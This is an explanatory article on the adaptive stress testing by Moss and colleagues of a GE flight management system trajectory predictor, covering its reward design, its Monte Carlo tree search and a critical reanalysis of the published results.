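# Adaptive stress testing of aircraft trajectory predictions: the work of Robert J. Moss and colleagues

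## What was tested, and why look for failures this way?

In 2020 six researchers from Stanford University, NASA and General Electric (GE) used adaptive stress testing (AST) to look for failures in the trajectory predictor of a flight management system (FMS). An FMS is the onboard computer system that plans an aircraft's route, predicts its flight path and guides its autopilot. GE was still developing this FMS for commercial aircraft, and the researchers wanted its engineers to learn of likely failures before it was installed in any aircraft. AST searches for failures with reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its choices by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Only the tester used machine learning, while the trajectory predictor is conventional, deterministic software, which means that the same inputs always produce the same path.

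Moss, Lee and colleagues presented *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* at the 2020 Digital Avionics Systems Conference. Robert J. Moss and Mykel J. Kochenderfer worked at the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory, Ritchie Lee at NASA Ames Research Center, Nicholas Visser and Joachim Hochwarth at GE Aviation, and James G. Lopez at GE Global Research. The two GE units supported the project through the Stanford Center for AI Safety, and NASA's System-Wide Safety project paid for part of it. GE made the software, helped fund the test and employed half the authors, so the test was not an independent assessment, though the arrangement suits a search for bugs during development. Moss reports on a personal website that the paper won conference awards for first place in student research and best of session in validation and verification. Moss had earlier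 worked on ACAS X, a new collision avoidance system for aircraft, and shared a team award from MIT Lincoln Laboratory for it.

### The flight management system and its trajectory predictor

Almost all corporate and commercial aircraft now carry a flight management system (FMS), according to *Airborne Navigation Databases* by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Randy Walter's handbook chapter *Flight Management Systems* divides the system's work into five functions. Navigation estimates where the aircraft is. Flight planning assembles the route the crew selects. Trajectory prediction computes the path the aircraft should follow along that route, performance computations supply figures such as take-off speeds, and guidance steers the aircraft along the computed path.

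The trajectory predictor takes in a flight plan, the estimated winds aloft, the weight of the aircraft and a "cost index" that balances the price of fuel against the time of arrival. The flight plan names the origin and destination airports and a series of waypoints, which are geographic points that the route passes through or turns at. Moss and colleagues concentrated on the airports, the waypoints and the winds.

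Seen from above, the predicted path consists of straight segments and turning arcs. An aircraft cannot change course on the spot, so the predictor has to work out how wide each turn will be. Walter gives the usual formulas:

$$r = \frac{v^2}{g \tan\phi}, \qquad \text{arc length} = \Delta\theta \cdot r$$

Here $r$ is the radius of the turn, $v$ the ground speed, $g$ gravitational acceleration, $\phi$ the bank angle and $\Delta\theta$ the change of course in radians. At a ground speed of 250 knots and a bank angle of 25 degrees, the radius is about 11,900 feet, and a 90-degree turn covers about 18,600 feet, or three nautical miles. A 30-knot tailwind would raise the ground speed to 280 knots and increase the radius by a quarter, so the predictor needs the winds even to draw the path on a map.

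The computed path matters because the aircraft follows it. Walter explains that the FMS measures the aircraft's distance from the path and the difference in direction, then sends roll commands to the autopilot to bring the aircraft back. If the path contains a wrong arc, the guidance may steer accurately towards the wrong place, depending on whether and how the rest of the FMS processes the path first.

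Wrong turns have occurred in service with another company's products. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Rockwell Collins, Inc. Flight Management Systems* (2020) describes a design error in two Rockwell Collins systems. When a crew edited a climb altitude or used automatic temperature compensation, the system deleted the published turn direction and could then command a turn the wrong way. A flight inspection at Fort St. John in Canada revealed the error, which the FAA judged could lead to a collision or to controlled flight into terrain.

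Moss and colleagues looked for a different kind of fault in GE's predictor. They calculated each turn's arc length from its angle and radius, and counted a failure event when the predictor's length differed from theirs by more than 10 feet. Ten feet is about 0.05 per cent of the 18,600-foot turn above and would hardly endanger an aircraft by itself. But an arc's angle and radius determine its length, so a mismatch suggests an error in the design or code.

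### Routes from a database, and random routes

GE's developers already had a way to look for failures. An FMS carries a navigational database, which holds airports, named waypoints, airways and the standard procedures for departure and arrival. During development the engineers ran the predictor over routes from such a database, working through the combinations of waypoints exhaustively. (Requirements-based testing, in which each test case comes from a written requirement, served for final certification.)

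Database routes are useful for testing because aircraft really fly them. They are also tidy, because the designers of airways and arrival procedures place the waypoints carefully. But crews can create new waypoints in flight. Walter lists many ways to do this, including by bearing and distance from a known point, by latitude and longitude, and by an offset along the existing route. A predictor could handle every published route correctly and still fail on a sequence of points that a crew might enter.

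A tester can look for those inputs by drawing flight plans at random from an assumed distribution and running each one, which is called direct Monte Carlo testing. This is simple and needs no knowledge of the software, but it becomes very slow when failures are rare. If one flight plan in a million triggers a failure, the tester needs a million runs on average to see the first, and 10,000 runs have only about a 1 per cent chance of finding any. The number of possible inputs is also very large. A route of 12 waypoints with only ten possible positions for each allows a trillion routes, before counting different winds. Moss and colleagues also describe each run of the predictor as computationally demanding, so they could not simply run more samples.

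The deeper weakness of random sampling is that it ignores earlier results, so a flight plan that almost caused a failure has no influence on the next draw. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) make this their main argument for a guided search in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, the fullest account of the method. They also consider formal verification, which means building a mathematical model of a system and proving or exhaustively checking that the model satisfies a safety property. Only formal verification can establish that no violation exists in the model, but it is hard to apply to large and complicated systems, so its users often simplify the model or check only parts of the system. AST can run the actual software, but it can't prove that no violation exists.

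For engineers with limited time, a guided search is more useful if it looks for failures that ordinary conditions might produce, rather than for any failure. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the test car's lane at the last moment. No driver, human or automatic, could avoid that collision, and a search that was free to choose such events would always find one. In a post on testing methods of this kind, the Stanford AI Lab separates falsification, which means finding any failure, from most likely failure analysis, which means finding the failure with the highest probability under a model of the conditions. It treats estimating the overall probability of failure as a further task with its own methods. AST performs most likely failure analysis, so its results are only as realistic as its model of the conditions.

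### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing (AST) came out of work on collision avoidance. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2015), Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues tested a prototype of a system that warns pilots about nearby aircraft. They searched simulated encounters, some with one other aircraft and some with several, for the events most likely to lead to a near mid-air collision. Their search was significantly better than direct Monte Carlo at finding such events and at finding probable ones. By 2020, researchers had also applied AST to autonomous cars and to a trajectory planning system. In the trajectory planning work, they had access to a full flight management system (FMS) and used sensor noise to disturb it.

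AST treats the search for a failure as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of making a sequence of choices. At each step, the process is in some state, and a decision-maker picks an action. The next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The decision-maker also receives a number called a reward. Reinforcement learning looks for a rule for choosing actions that maximizes the expected total reward.

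In AST the decision-maker is the learner, and its actions are disturbances, such as a gust of wind, an error in a sensor, or a manoeuvre by another aircraft. At each step, the learner picks a disturbance, and a simulator applies it to the environment around the system under test. The system responds as it would in service. The simulator then passes four values to the reward function: the probability of the disturbance, whether a failure event has occurred, how close the run has come to one (the miss distance), and whether the run is over. The reward function combines these into a single number, which the learner uses to adjust its later choices. The reward is highest when the system fails, so the learner acts as an adversary to the system, but every improbable disturbance lowers the reward.

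The system under test is strictly a black box, so the tester sees its inputs and outputs but not how its code works. Moss and colleagues describe the simulator as a grey box because the tester needs to know how probable each disturbance was, and only the model of the environment can provide that. In their study, the system under test was the trajectory predictor, and the tester could see how the simulator sampled waypoints and winds.

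The method can work even when most of the simulator's workings are hidden. The collision avoidance software that Lee and colleagues tested for their 2018 account was a compiled program whose internal state they could not read, so they had the learner choose seeds instead of disturbances. A seed is a number that fixes the output of a random number generator. Each seed leads to one particular disturbance, and the same series of seeds replays the same run exactly, so engineers can reproduce a failure. A company can also let outside researchers test its product this way without showing them the source code.

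The standard reward has three cases:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure event} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ \log p & \text{at every step before the end} \end{cases}$$

$R_E$ is a nonnegative constant, usually zero. The miss distance $d$ is positive when a run ends safely, so the learner receives a penalty for a safe run, which is smaller for a near miss than for a wide one. This lets the learner make progress before it has found any failures. When a tester has no sensible measure of closeness to failure, Lee and colleagues suggest a large fixed penalty instead, though this slows the search.

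The term $\log p$ is the log-likelihood of the disturbance at that step, and it favours probable paths. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps (or probability densities, for continuous quantities such as wind speed), whereas reinforcement learning adds rewards. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. For example, two paths of two steps each might both end in a failure. The first has step probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, so its overall probability is 0.02. The second has 0.3 and 0.01, which gives 0.003. In natural logarithms, the first path earns −2.30 − 1.61 = −3.91 and the second earns −1.20 − 4.61 = −5.81. Reinforcement learning therefore favours the first path, which is more probable overall even though the second begins with a likelier step. The same holds for any two failures, because $R_E$ adds the same amount to both.

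A safe run can score higher than a failure if the miss-distance penalty is too small. Suppose a run has two steps of probability 0.5 and ends safely with a miss distance of 1. Its reward is −1.39 − 1 = −2.39, which is higher than the reward for the better of the two failures, so the learner would favor the safe run. With a miss distance of 100, the reward would be −101.39, far below that failure's. Lee and colleagues therefore require a sufficiently large gap between the reward for a failure and the penalty for a safe run. In practice, somebody has to scale the miss distance to suit the size of the log-likelihoods.

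This reward also suits a system that reacts during a run, as a collision avoidance system does when another aircraft turns. GE's trajectory predictor takes a complete flight plan and returns the complete path, with nothing to observe in between. Moss and colleagues could have called it repeatedly with partial flight plans, but they judged that this would take too much computation and was unnecessary. They treated each waypoint as one step of the decision process, ran the predictor after the plan was complete, and changed the reward and the search to suit this approach.

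## How does the search find likely failures?

Standard adaptive stress testing (AST) chooses disturbances while a simulation runs, and the system's reaction to one disturbance affects which later ones will be dangerous. GE's trajectory predictor has no such intermediate reactions because it works only from a complete flight plan. Moss (2021) calls it an open-loop system in *Algorithms for Efficient Validation of Black-Box Systems*.

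An earlier test of flight-planning software did not have this obstacle. According to Moss and colleagues, Lee, Puig-Navarro and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Planning Systems*, ran a full flight management system (FMS) on a simulated aircraft and added noise to its sensors. An error in one sensor reading could change what the system did next, so standard AST suited the test. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, say that work concerned small unmanned aircraft. Moss and colleagues did not simulate an aircraft, and the disturbances in their test were the waypoints and winds in the flight plan.

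Moss and colleagues use adaptive stress testing (AST) with episodic reward. The search chooses one waypoint per step and runs the predictor only once, at the end. Every step before the last earns zero reward, and the search passes the final reward back to the choices that led to it. Running the predictor after each waypoint of a 12-waypoint plan would take 12 runs instead of one, so 5,000 plans would take 60,000 runs instead of 5,000.

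The drawback is that the learner gets less information. It receives one number for all 12 choices, and that number doesn't identify which waypoint caused a failure. The search has to infer this by comparing many plans that share some waypoints.

### Drawing a flight plan

The simulator starts at the origin airport and places each waypoint by its direction and distance from the one before. It also draws a wind direction and a wind speed for each waypoint. All four values come from independent normal distributions (bell curves):

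| Quantity | Mean | Spread | Basis for the values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction from the previous waypoint | 180° | 45° | A domain expert's judgement |
| Distance from the previous waypoint | 50 nautical miles | 30 nautical miles | A domain expert's judgement |
| Wind direction | −88.5° | 39.5° | Weather observations |
| Wind speed | 66.8 knots | 24.4 knots | Weather observations |

The spreads that Moss and colleagues list in a covariance matrix are best read as standard deviations. Such a matrix normally holds variances, but these entries are in degrees, miles and knots rather than the squares of those units.

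These distributions define what "likely" means in this test. A typical route heads roughly south in legs of about 50 nautical miles. Because the draws are independent, the wind at one waypoint is unrelated to the wind at the next, whereas real winds usually change gradually along a route. About 5 per cent of the distances drawn are negative, and Moss and colleagues do not explain how the simulator handles them. If it replaced a negative distance with zero, the new waypoint would be at the same position as the previous one.

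The log-likelihood of a flight plan is the sum of the log densities of its draws, and a plan with 12 waypoints has 48 draws. With the spreads above, a plan with every value at its mean has a log-likelihood of −213. An ordinary plan has a log-likelihood of about −237, which corresponds to a density of about 10⁻¹⁰³. Lipkis and Agogino warn that readers can easily mistake such densities for evidence of exceptionally low risk. The density of a single plan is not a probability of failure, because it doesn't measure how many similar plans would also fail.

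The learner picks a seed, which fixes all four draws for that waypoint, rather than setting the four values directly. Moss (2021), in *POMDPStressTesting.jl*, recommends seeds when the tester cannot reach the underlying distributions or when the environment is complex, and notes that sampling from the distributions directly gives finer control. Neighbouring seeds produce unrelated draws, so the learner can keep a waypoint or replace it with a different one, but cannot move the waypoint half a mile east to see whether the discrepancy grows.

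### Measuring how close a plan came to failure

With $\beta$ for the predictor's arc length, $\alpha$ for the angle of the turn and $r$ for its radius, the condition for a failure event is

$$|\beta - \alpha r| > h, \qquad h = 10 \text{ feet}$$

The published formula for $\alpha$ is the difference between the bearings from the centre of the turn to its start and end, plus a full circle. Used as written, it would overstate the length of every right turn by a full circumference and make every right turn a failure, so the working code presumably removes complete circles.

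The miss distance uses the largest discrepancy anywhere on the path:

$$d = 100 \log\left(\frac{h}{\max|\beta - \alpha r|}\right)$$

The miss distance is zero when the discrepancy is exactly 10 feet, because the ratio is then 1. It is positive for smaller discrepancies and negative for larger ones. The logarithm lets the same scale cover discrepancies from a fraction of an inch to several miles. Moss and colleagues chose the factor of 100 to bring the miss distance into the same range as the log-likelihood, which would otherwise have dominated the reward.

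### The modified reward

In the standard AST reward, every failure earns the same constant, and only the log-likelihood separates one failure from another. Moss and colleagues wanted the search to favour severe failures as well as likely ones, so they used a different formula:

$$R = \begin{cases} 100(\log p - d) & \text{if the episode ends in a failure event} \\ \log p - d & \text{if it ends without one} \\ 0 & \text{at every step before the end} \end{cases}$$

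Here $p$ is the probability density of the whole flight plan. Adding the log-likelihood to the reward at the end instead of step by step does not change its total, because the method does not discount later rewards.

The worked example below shows an odd feature of this formula. Its values are calculated from the paper's formulas and do not appear in the paper itself. The calculation uses natural logarithms and assumes a log-likelihood of −240, which is close to that of an ordinary plan.

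| Largest discrepancy | Miss distance | Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 feet | 461 | No failure | about −700 |
| 9.9 feet | 1 | No failure | about −240 |
| 20 feet | −69 | Failure | about −17,000 |
| 110 feet | −240 | Failure | about 0 |
| 3 nautical miles | −751 | Failure | about +51,000 |

The reward rises steadily as the discrepancy grows towards 10 feet. Just past 10 feet, it drops from about −240 to about −24,000, because the log-likelihood is negative and the multiplier of 100 magnifies it. The reward becomes positive only when the discrepancy reaches about 110 feet. A marginal failure therefore scores far lower than a plan with no failure, even though the search is meant to find failures.

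The position of the crossover has no physical meaning either. If the simulator measured the legs in feet instead of nautical miles, the density of the same flight plan would be lower, and its log-likelihood would fall by about 105. The reward would then turn positive at about 310 feet. Adding a large enough bonus for failures would avoid both problems, since every failure would then have a higher reward than every safe run.

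Moss and colleagues caution that this reward may not suit other AST problems. The reward probably did little harm in their test if most failures were as large as their published example, which overshoots the end of the turn by about 3 nautical miles. A tester who cared about discrepancies of 20 or 50 feet would need a different reward.

The formula also affects the balance between severity and likelihood. Among failures, doubling the discrepancy raises the score as much as multiplying the probability density by about 10³⁰. For a plan with 48 random values, moving every value from its mean to only 1.7 standard deviations away lowers the density by about that factor. The search will therefore accept a noticeably stranger flight plan if it produces a bigger error. It looks for failures that are both severe and reasonably likely, whereas the standard reward favors the most likely failure of any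 size.

### One episode of the tree search

The learner is a version of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). It stores the choices tried so far as a tree. The root is an empty flight plan, each branch is a seed for the next waypoint, and each node is the partial route that results. The search cannot observe the predictor partway through a plan, so it identifies each node by the list of seeds leading to it. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) write in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that this is common in safety testing because a continuous simulation rarely reaches the same state twice.

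An episode proceeds as follows:

1. Selection. Starting from the root, the search follows existing branches. At each node it normally takes the seed with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

   where $Q(s,a)$ is the average reward of earlier episodes that used seed $a$ at node $s$, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the node, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried that seed there. The square-root term is larger for seeds with few tries, so it encourages exploration. Moss and colleagues set $c$ to 10.

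2. Expansion. When the search reaches a partial route that is not yet in the tree, it adds a node for it.

3. Rollout. The search fills in the remaining waypoints, mostly with random seeds, until the plan has all 12.

4. Evaluation. The predictor runs once on the complete plan. The simulator measures the largest arc length discrepancy and computes the reward.

5. Backpropagation. The search adds this reward to the running average of every seed it selected in the tree on the way to that plan.

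If a seed for the first waypoint has an average reward of −700 over four safe episodes, and the fifth ends in a 3-mile failure worth 51,000, the average rises to about 9,600. The exploration term is much smaller. After 1,000 visits to a node, it adds about 26 points to a seed tried once before and less than 3 points to a seed tried 100 times. It can influence the choice between two safe plans, since the rewards for discrepancies of 0.1 and 0.2 feet differ by only 69 points, but it can hardly move the search away from a large failure. With these settings, MCTS should behave much like random sampling until it finds a large failure, and then concentrate on the routes around it.

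The same averaging steers the search away from marginal failures. If the fifth episode had instead produced a 20-foot failure, the average would have fallen to about −4,000, and the search would have avoided that seed even though it had just helped to expose a fault.

### Three changes to the search

Ordinary MCTS assumes a limited list of options at each node, like the legal moves in a board game. Here the supply of seeds is effectively endless, and a search that always tried a new one would never learn which were good. Moss and colleagues used a common remedy called progressive widening, which lets the number of seeds at a node grow slowly with the number of visits $N$. Their limit was

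$$10 \cdot N^{0.3}$$

This limit allows about 40 seeds after 100 visits and 129 after 5,000. For roughly the first 27 visits, the limit exceeds the number of visits, so the search tries a new seed every time. After that, it starts returning to earlier choices. Over a run of 5,000 episodes, each of the 129 first waypoints would get about 39 visits on average, which is barely enough to start comparing second waypoints. The tree can therefore become deep only along the few routes the search visits far more often than others.

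The second change is that each choice leads to exactly one next node, because a seed always produces the same waypoint and wind. In many applications of MCTS, the same action can lead to different results, so the tree has to branch again for each possible outcome. This search instead stores the next node the first time it tries a seed at a given point and retrieves it on later visits, so the seed's average reward always applies to the same partial route.

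Moss and colleagues also changed the rollout, which otherwise chooses seeds at random. When six of the 12 waypoints remain, the search uses the best seed found so far for one step. Each waypoint's position is relative to the one before, so this seed should reproduce the same leg and wind in a different part of a new route. If an unusually short leg caused an earlier failure, the search can quickly try that leg elsewhere. Moss and colleagues say this step helps find failures faster, but they do not report a run without it.

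A drawback of AST, according to Lipkis and Agogino, is that the failures it finds are usually very similar, and that with enough training the best ones will all be slight variations on a single solution. They attribute this to how AST defines its goal rather than to any particular search algorithm. Reusing the best seed probably makes the failures even more alike, since it puts the same seed into many new plans.

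### Applying the method to other systems

AST does not demand much of a simulator. Lee and colleagues, in their original work on collision avoidance, asked for some basic controls, a way to check whether certain conditions held, and a way to control the randomness. In the trajectory predictor study, Moss and colleagues turned similar requirements into six functions that a user has to write:

| Function | What it does |
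|---|---|
| Initialize | Resets the simulation and the system under test |
| Evaluate | Runs the system and returns the three values below |
| Transition | Gives the probability of the sampled conditions |
| MissDistance | Measures how close the run came to a failure |
| IsEvent | Reports whether a failure event occurred |
| IsTerminal | Reports whether the run is over |

Of these, only Transition needs access to the model of the environment. The functions can call programs in C++, Python or MATLAB, or run an executable file from the command line, so a company doesn't have to rewrite its product to test it.

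A tester would mainly change MissDistance and IsEvent to look for a different kind of fault in the same predictor. Moss defines three more FMS failure events in an appendix to the thesis, called tangency kinks, disconnections and course directions, each with its own miss distance.

Moss released the software as POMDPStressTesting.jl, an open-source Julia package. It builds on an earlier package from Lee's work and connects to POMDPs.jl, a wider collection of Julia tools for decision problems. This lets a user switch search algorithms without changing the six functions. Besides MCTS, the package offers two deep reinforcement learning algorithms, the cross-entropy method, and random search as a baseline. Moss distinguishes the package from tools such as S-TaLiRo, Breach and FalStar, which search for failures without trying to find the most likely ones. The AST Toolbox, a Python package, serves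 much the same purpose, and Moss had contributed to it before writing the Julia version for better performance. By 2021, researchers were also using POMDPStressTesting.jl to study failures of autonomous vehicles and lunar rovers.

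## What did the experiment find, and what do its numbers mean?

Moss and colleagues compared their tree search with three other ways of choosing flight plans. The simulated plans ran from San Francisco to Los Angeles with up to 12 waypoints between them. Each method had 5,000 episodes, with one predictor run per episode. They ran each method once from a fixed initial seed, so the published spreads show how much results varied between episodes, but not how much they would change if the whole experiment started from a different seed.

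One baseline was direct Monte Carlo, without reusing the best seed. A second baseline drew 5,000 routes at random from the navigational database. This sample only partly represents the exhaustive checks that GE's engineers ran on the database.

The third baseline was the cross-entropy method, which draws a batch of plans, keeps the best ones and refits its sampling distribution to them. Failures should then become more common from batch to batch. If an early batch contains no failures, the method has nothing to fit. A common remedy, according to *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, is to loosen the threshold for failure until a chosen share of the batch passes it, often between 1 and 20 per cent. The method then relies on the miss distance to lead it towards real failures. Moss and colleagues also changed the starting distribution, cutting the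 average distance between waypoints from 50 nautical miles to 1 and the spread from 30 to 3.

| Method | Failures in 5,000 | First failure (episode) | Mean miss distance | Minimum miss distance | Relative likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database routes | 0 | none | 560.21 | 410.98 | none |
| Direct Monte Carlo | 5 | 128 | 407.44 | −1,127.7 | 1.0 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | 249 | 625.65 | −1,077.3 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁶¹ |
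| AST with tree search | 4,394 | 61 | −923.49 | −1,147.9 | 13.1 |

AST behaved much like direct Monte Carlo at first, but at about episode 500 it began to concentrate on failures it had already found. Only 606 of its 5,000 episodes ended safely, so if nearly all of the first 500 were safe, about 98 per cent of the later ones failed.

### Failure counts and failure rates

AST's 4,394 failures make up 88 per cent of its episodes. This is not the predictor's failure rate across all flight plans, because the search chose most of the plans it tested after similar ones had failed. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023), a later paper on a neural network that detects runways, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues used the share of failing runs to measure how well a search finds failures, and estimated the probability of failure separately.

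The direct Monte Carlo result does estimate a failure rate, because its plans came straight from the assumed distribution. Five failures in 5,000 plans give a rate of 0.1 per cent, but with so few failures the estimate is rough, and a standard 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.23 per cent. For the database routes, zero failures in 5,000 is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.06 per cent. These ranges, calculated here from the published counts, overlap. If database routes and random plans failed equally often, all five failures would still fall among the random plans about one time in 32. The counts therefore suggest that database routes fail less often, but do not establish it.

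The episode of the first failure is even weaker evidence. At a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, random sampling needs 1,000 episodes on average to find a failure. It has about a 12 per cent chance of finding one by episode 128, as direct Monte Carlo did, and about a 6 per cent chance of finding one by episode 61, as AST did. Both results were somewhat lucky, and one run of each method is not enough to show that AST reaches its first failure sooner. Moss and colleagues remark that every method they simulated found a failure early, and that failures may be common in their simulated environment.

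### Discrepancies in feet and miles

The miss distance is a scaled logarithm, so its size is hard to picture. Inverting the formula turns the values back into lengths, which Moss and colleagues do not list:

| Method | Length at the mean miss distance | Largest discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Database routes | 0.04 feet | 0.16 feet |
| Direct Monte Carlo | 0.17 feet | 130 nautical miles |
| Cross-entropy method | 0.02 feet | 79 nautical miles |
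| AST with tree search | 17 nautical miles | 159 nautical miles |

The worst database route was off by about two inches, roughly the same as a typical random plan. The worst failure was off by more than half the distance from San Francisco to Los Angeles. That figure measures an inconsistency in the predictor's output, not how far an aircraft would stray.

The 17-mile figure for AST averages safe plans and failures together, so it isn't typical of either. Moss and colleagues found that AST's safe plans had miss distances similar to those of direct Monte Carlo. If the two averages were equal, AST's failures must have averaged about −1,107, or a little over 100 nautical miles.

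Safe plans were thus typically off by inches, while failures were off by many miles. A search guided by miss distance works best when the discrepancy grows gradually as a plan gets closer to failing, and these lengths provide little evidence that it does. A plan that is off by 0.2 feet may be no closer to failing than one that is off by 0.05 feet. Moss and colleagues reached a similar view after seeing that AST initially resembled direct Monte Carlo, and they called the miss distance a noisy measurement of the true distance to a failure.

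This also helps explain why the cross-entropy method, which refits its distribution to the plans with the smallest miss distances, did poorly. Moss and colleagues report that it settled in a local minimum, a region that is best only compared with its surroundings. The method was meant to find large discrepancies, but its average discrepancy was smaller than that of unguided sampling. The researchers' change to the starting distribution may have contributed, since the method began with much shorter legs than the other simulated plans had.

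### Waypoints that nearly coincide

The failure that Moss and colleagues illustrate involves two waypoints about 0.08 nautical miles (486 feet) apart. On their map, the pair lies over the Pacific, roughly 150 nautical miles from San Francisco. The predicted arc should end near the waypoints but continues about 3 nautical miles too far. This failure is far smaller than the average of about 100 miles calculated above, so it's probably not typical.

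Many of the other failures came from two duplicate waypoints in a row. Moss and colleagues describe such duplicates as possible but unlikely under their distribution. They add that some failures found only by AST had waypoints that were close together but not identical. Moss reports in the thesis that duplicates do not always cause a failure and that the arrangement of neighbouring waypoints matters.

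The published distributions support that observation. Under the assumed distribution, between 0.3 and 0.6 per cent of 12-waypoint plans should contain two waypoints within 486 feet of each other, depending on how the simulator treats negative distances. That is 16 to 32 plans in 5,000, but direct Monte Carlo found only five failures. The contrast is sharper for the cross-entropy method. Under its starting distribution, between a tenth and a fifth of plans should contain such a pair, yet its first failure came at episode 249, so closeness alone was evidently not enough to cause a failure.

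A close pair is useful to the developers because it gives them a specific kind of input to examine, one that 5,000 database routes did not expose as a problem. Moss also says that the engineers received a set of failing plans as input files, so they could reproduce each error exactly and check whether a correction removed it.

### Why the failures were so alike

Moss and colleagues note that some of the failures may differ only slightly from one another, because the search exploits those it has already found. The size of the rewards makes this almost inevitable, since a failure of 100 nautical miles in an otherwise ordinary plan earns about 87,000 points, while the exploration term adds only about 30 points to a rarely tried seed, even after 5,000 visits to a node.

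This is a known weakness of the selection formula. Schmöcker, Schnell and Dockhorn (2025), in *Investigating Scale Independent UCT Exploration Factor Strategies*, explain that the search becomes greedy when the exploration constant is far smaller than the average rewards and picks almost uniformly when it is far larger. They tested ways of setting the constant on planning problems and two-player games, and found that a fixed value performed poorly across tasks with very different reward scales. They recommend using twice the standard deviation of the average rewards stored in the tree. Moss and colleagues used a constant of 10 in the trajectory predictor test, but this rule would probably have given one in the thousands or more.

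A greedy search can produce a long list of failures from a single discovery. Suppose that two nearly coincident waypoints early in a plan cause an error. The search can keep the seeds that produced them and vary only the waypoints that come afterwards, and every new ending that leaves the error in place adds one to the count. (Progressive widening still forces it to try some new seeds, but only at a slowly falling rate.)

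The standard deviation that Moss and colleagues report for AST's miss distances, 497, is consistent with this. If the safe plans resembled those of direct Monte Carlo, the gap between safe plans and failures would alone produce a standard deviation of about 495. That would leave little variation among the failures, so most of them would have to be similar in size. Similar sizes do not prove a common cause, but they suggest that the 4,394 failures represent far fewer distinct problems.

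An earlier experiment on cars showed that the search can keep finding the same kind of failure. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, simulated two cars and two pedestrians at a crossing and used tree search to find 25 failures. In all 25, a pedestrian moved too close to the leading car, usually after the car had stopped. They then ran the search for the same number of iterations, but rewarded it for finding failures unlike its earlier ones. Fifteen of the new failures were the same kind as before. In four others the car was at fault for coming too close to a pedestrian, and in six the second car came too close to the first.

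The cars and the trajectory predictor had different reward formulas, so the multiplier of 100 cannot be the whole explanation. Lipkis and Agogino blamed the goal of AST itself. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) describes the same drawback in searches for individual failures generally.

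Finding similar failures repeatedly is less of a problem in debugging than it would be in a safety assessment. An engineer needs only one reproducible case to start looking for a fault, and can run the search again after correcting it. But a search that uses about 4,400 runs on similar versions of one failure has few left for finding a second fault.

### How likely the failures were

Moss and colleagues report that AST's failures had a relative likelihood about an order of magnitude greater than those of direct Monte Carlo. This rests on the figure of 13.1, which does not match the formula they print for it:

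$$\text{relative likelihood} = \frac{\log p_{\text{method}}}{\log p_{\text{Monte Carlo}}}$$

Moss and colleagues' plot of the failures' log-likelihoods runs from −700 to −200. The ratio of any two numbers in that range is between about 0.29 and 3.5, so the formula cannot produce 13.1 or 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁶¹. It would also rank the methods backwards, since they say that values above one mean a higher likelihood, but dividing one negative logarithm by another gives a less likely set of failures a higher score.

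The figures make sense as ratios of the likelihoods themselves. A ratio of 13.1 would then be a difference of about 2.6 in log-likelihood. This gain is small, since the most likely plan possible has a log-likelihood about 24 higher than an ordinary plan's.

The comparison also depends on only five Monte Carlo failures. The log-likelihood of random plans with 48 normally distributed values has a standard deviation of about 4.9. If failing plans vary as much, the average of five has a standard error of about 2.2. The gap of 2.6 is only slightly larger, so a different set of five failures could plausibly have erased it. AST clearly finds more failures than random sampling, but the evidence that it finds likelier ones is therefore weak.

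The comparison with the cross-entropy method is much more secure. A ratio of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁶¹ is a difference of about 369 in log-likelihood. A plan that much less likely than an ordinary one would have to have its 48 values around four standard deviations from their means. Wind speed, for example, averages 67 knots, and four standard deviations above that is 164 knots. The method had evidently moved towards very strange flight plans.

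By contrast, AST's failing plans need not look unusual under the assumed distribution. Shortening one leg from 50 nautical miles to zero lowers the density of the whole plan by a factor of only about four, well within the ordinary variation between random plans. Pairs of waypoints within a few hundred feet of each other are rare because that range of distances is so narrow, not because the density there is especially low. A high log-likelihood is therefore not evidence that crews often enter such pairs.

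### Realism of the flight plans

The unexplained negative distances are a more basic problem, because about 44 per cent of 12-waypoint plans contain at least one. If the simulator changed them to zero, nearly half of all plans would contain an exact duplicate waypoint, which is hard to reconcile with their description of duplicates as unlikely. If it placed the waypoint in the opposite direction, many routes would double back. Yet without adjustment or rounding, draws from a continuous distribution would almost never produce an exact duplicate.

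The duplicates caused many of the failures, so their origin matters. If they came from the way the simulator handled impossible distances, they would reveal a real inconsistency in the predictor's output, but their frequency in the test would be an artefact of the simulator. In the 2023 runway study, Moss and colleagues modelled the distance to the runway with a truncated normal distribution, whose lower limit excludes negative values.

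The routes were also unlike normal flights to Los Angeles. Twelve waypoints drawn from the assumed distribution take an aircraft about 440 nautical miles south on average. From San Francisco, this puts the last waypoint over the Pacific, about 300 nautical miles from Los Angeles and slightly further from it than San Francisco is, so the aircraft would have to turn back. Such routes are reasonable for a stress test, since the predictor should handle any route it accepts. But they are a poor basis for estimating how often failures would occur in airline service, and this limitation also applies to the 0.1 per cent from direct Monte Carlo.

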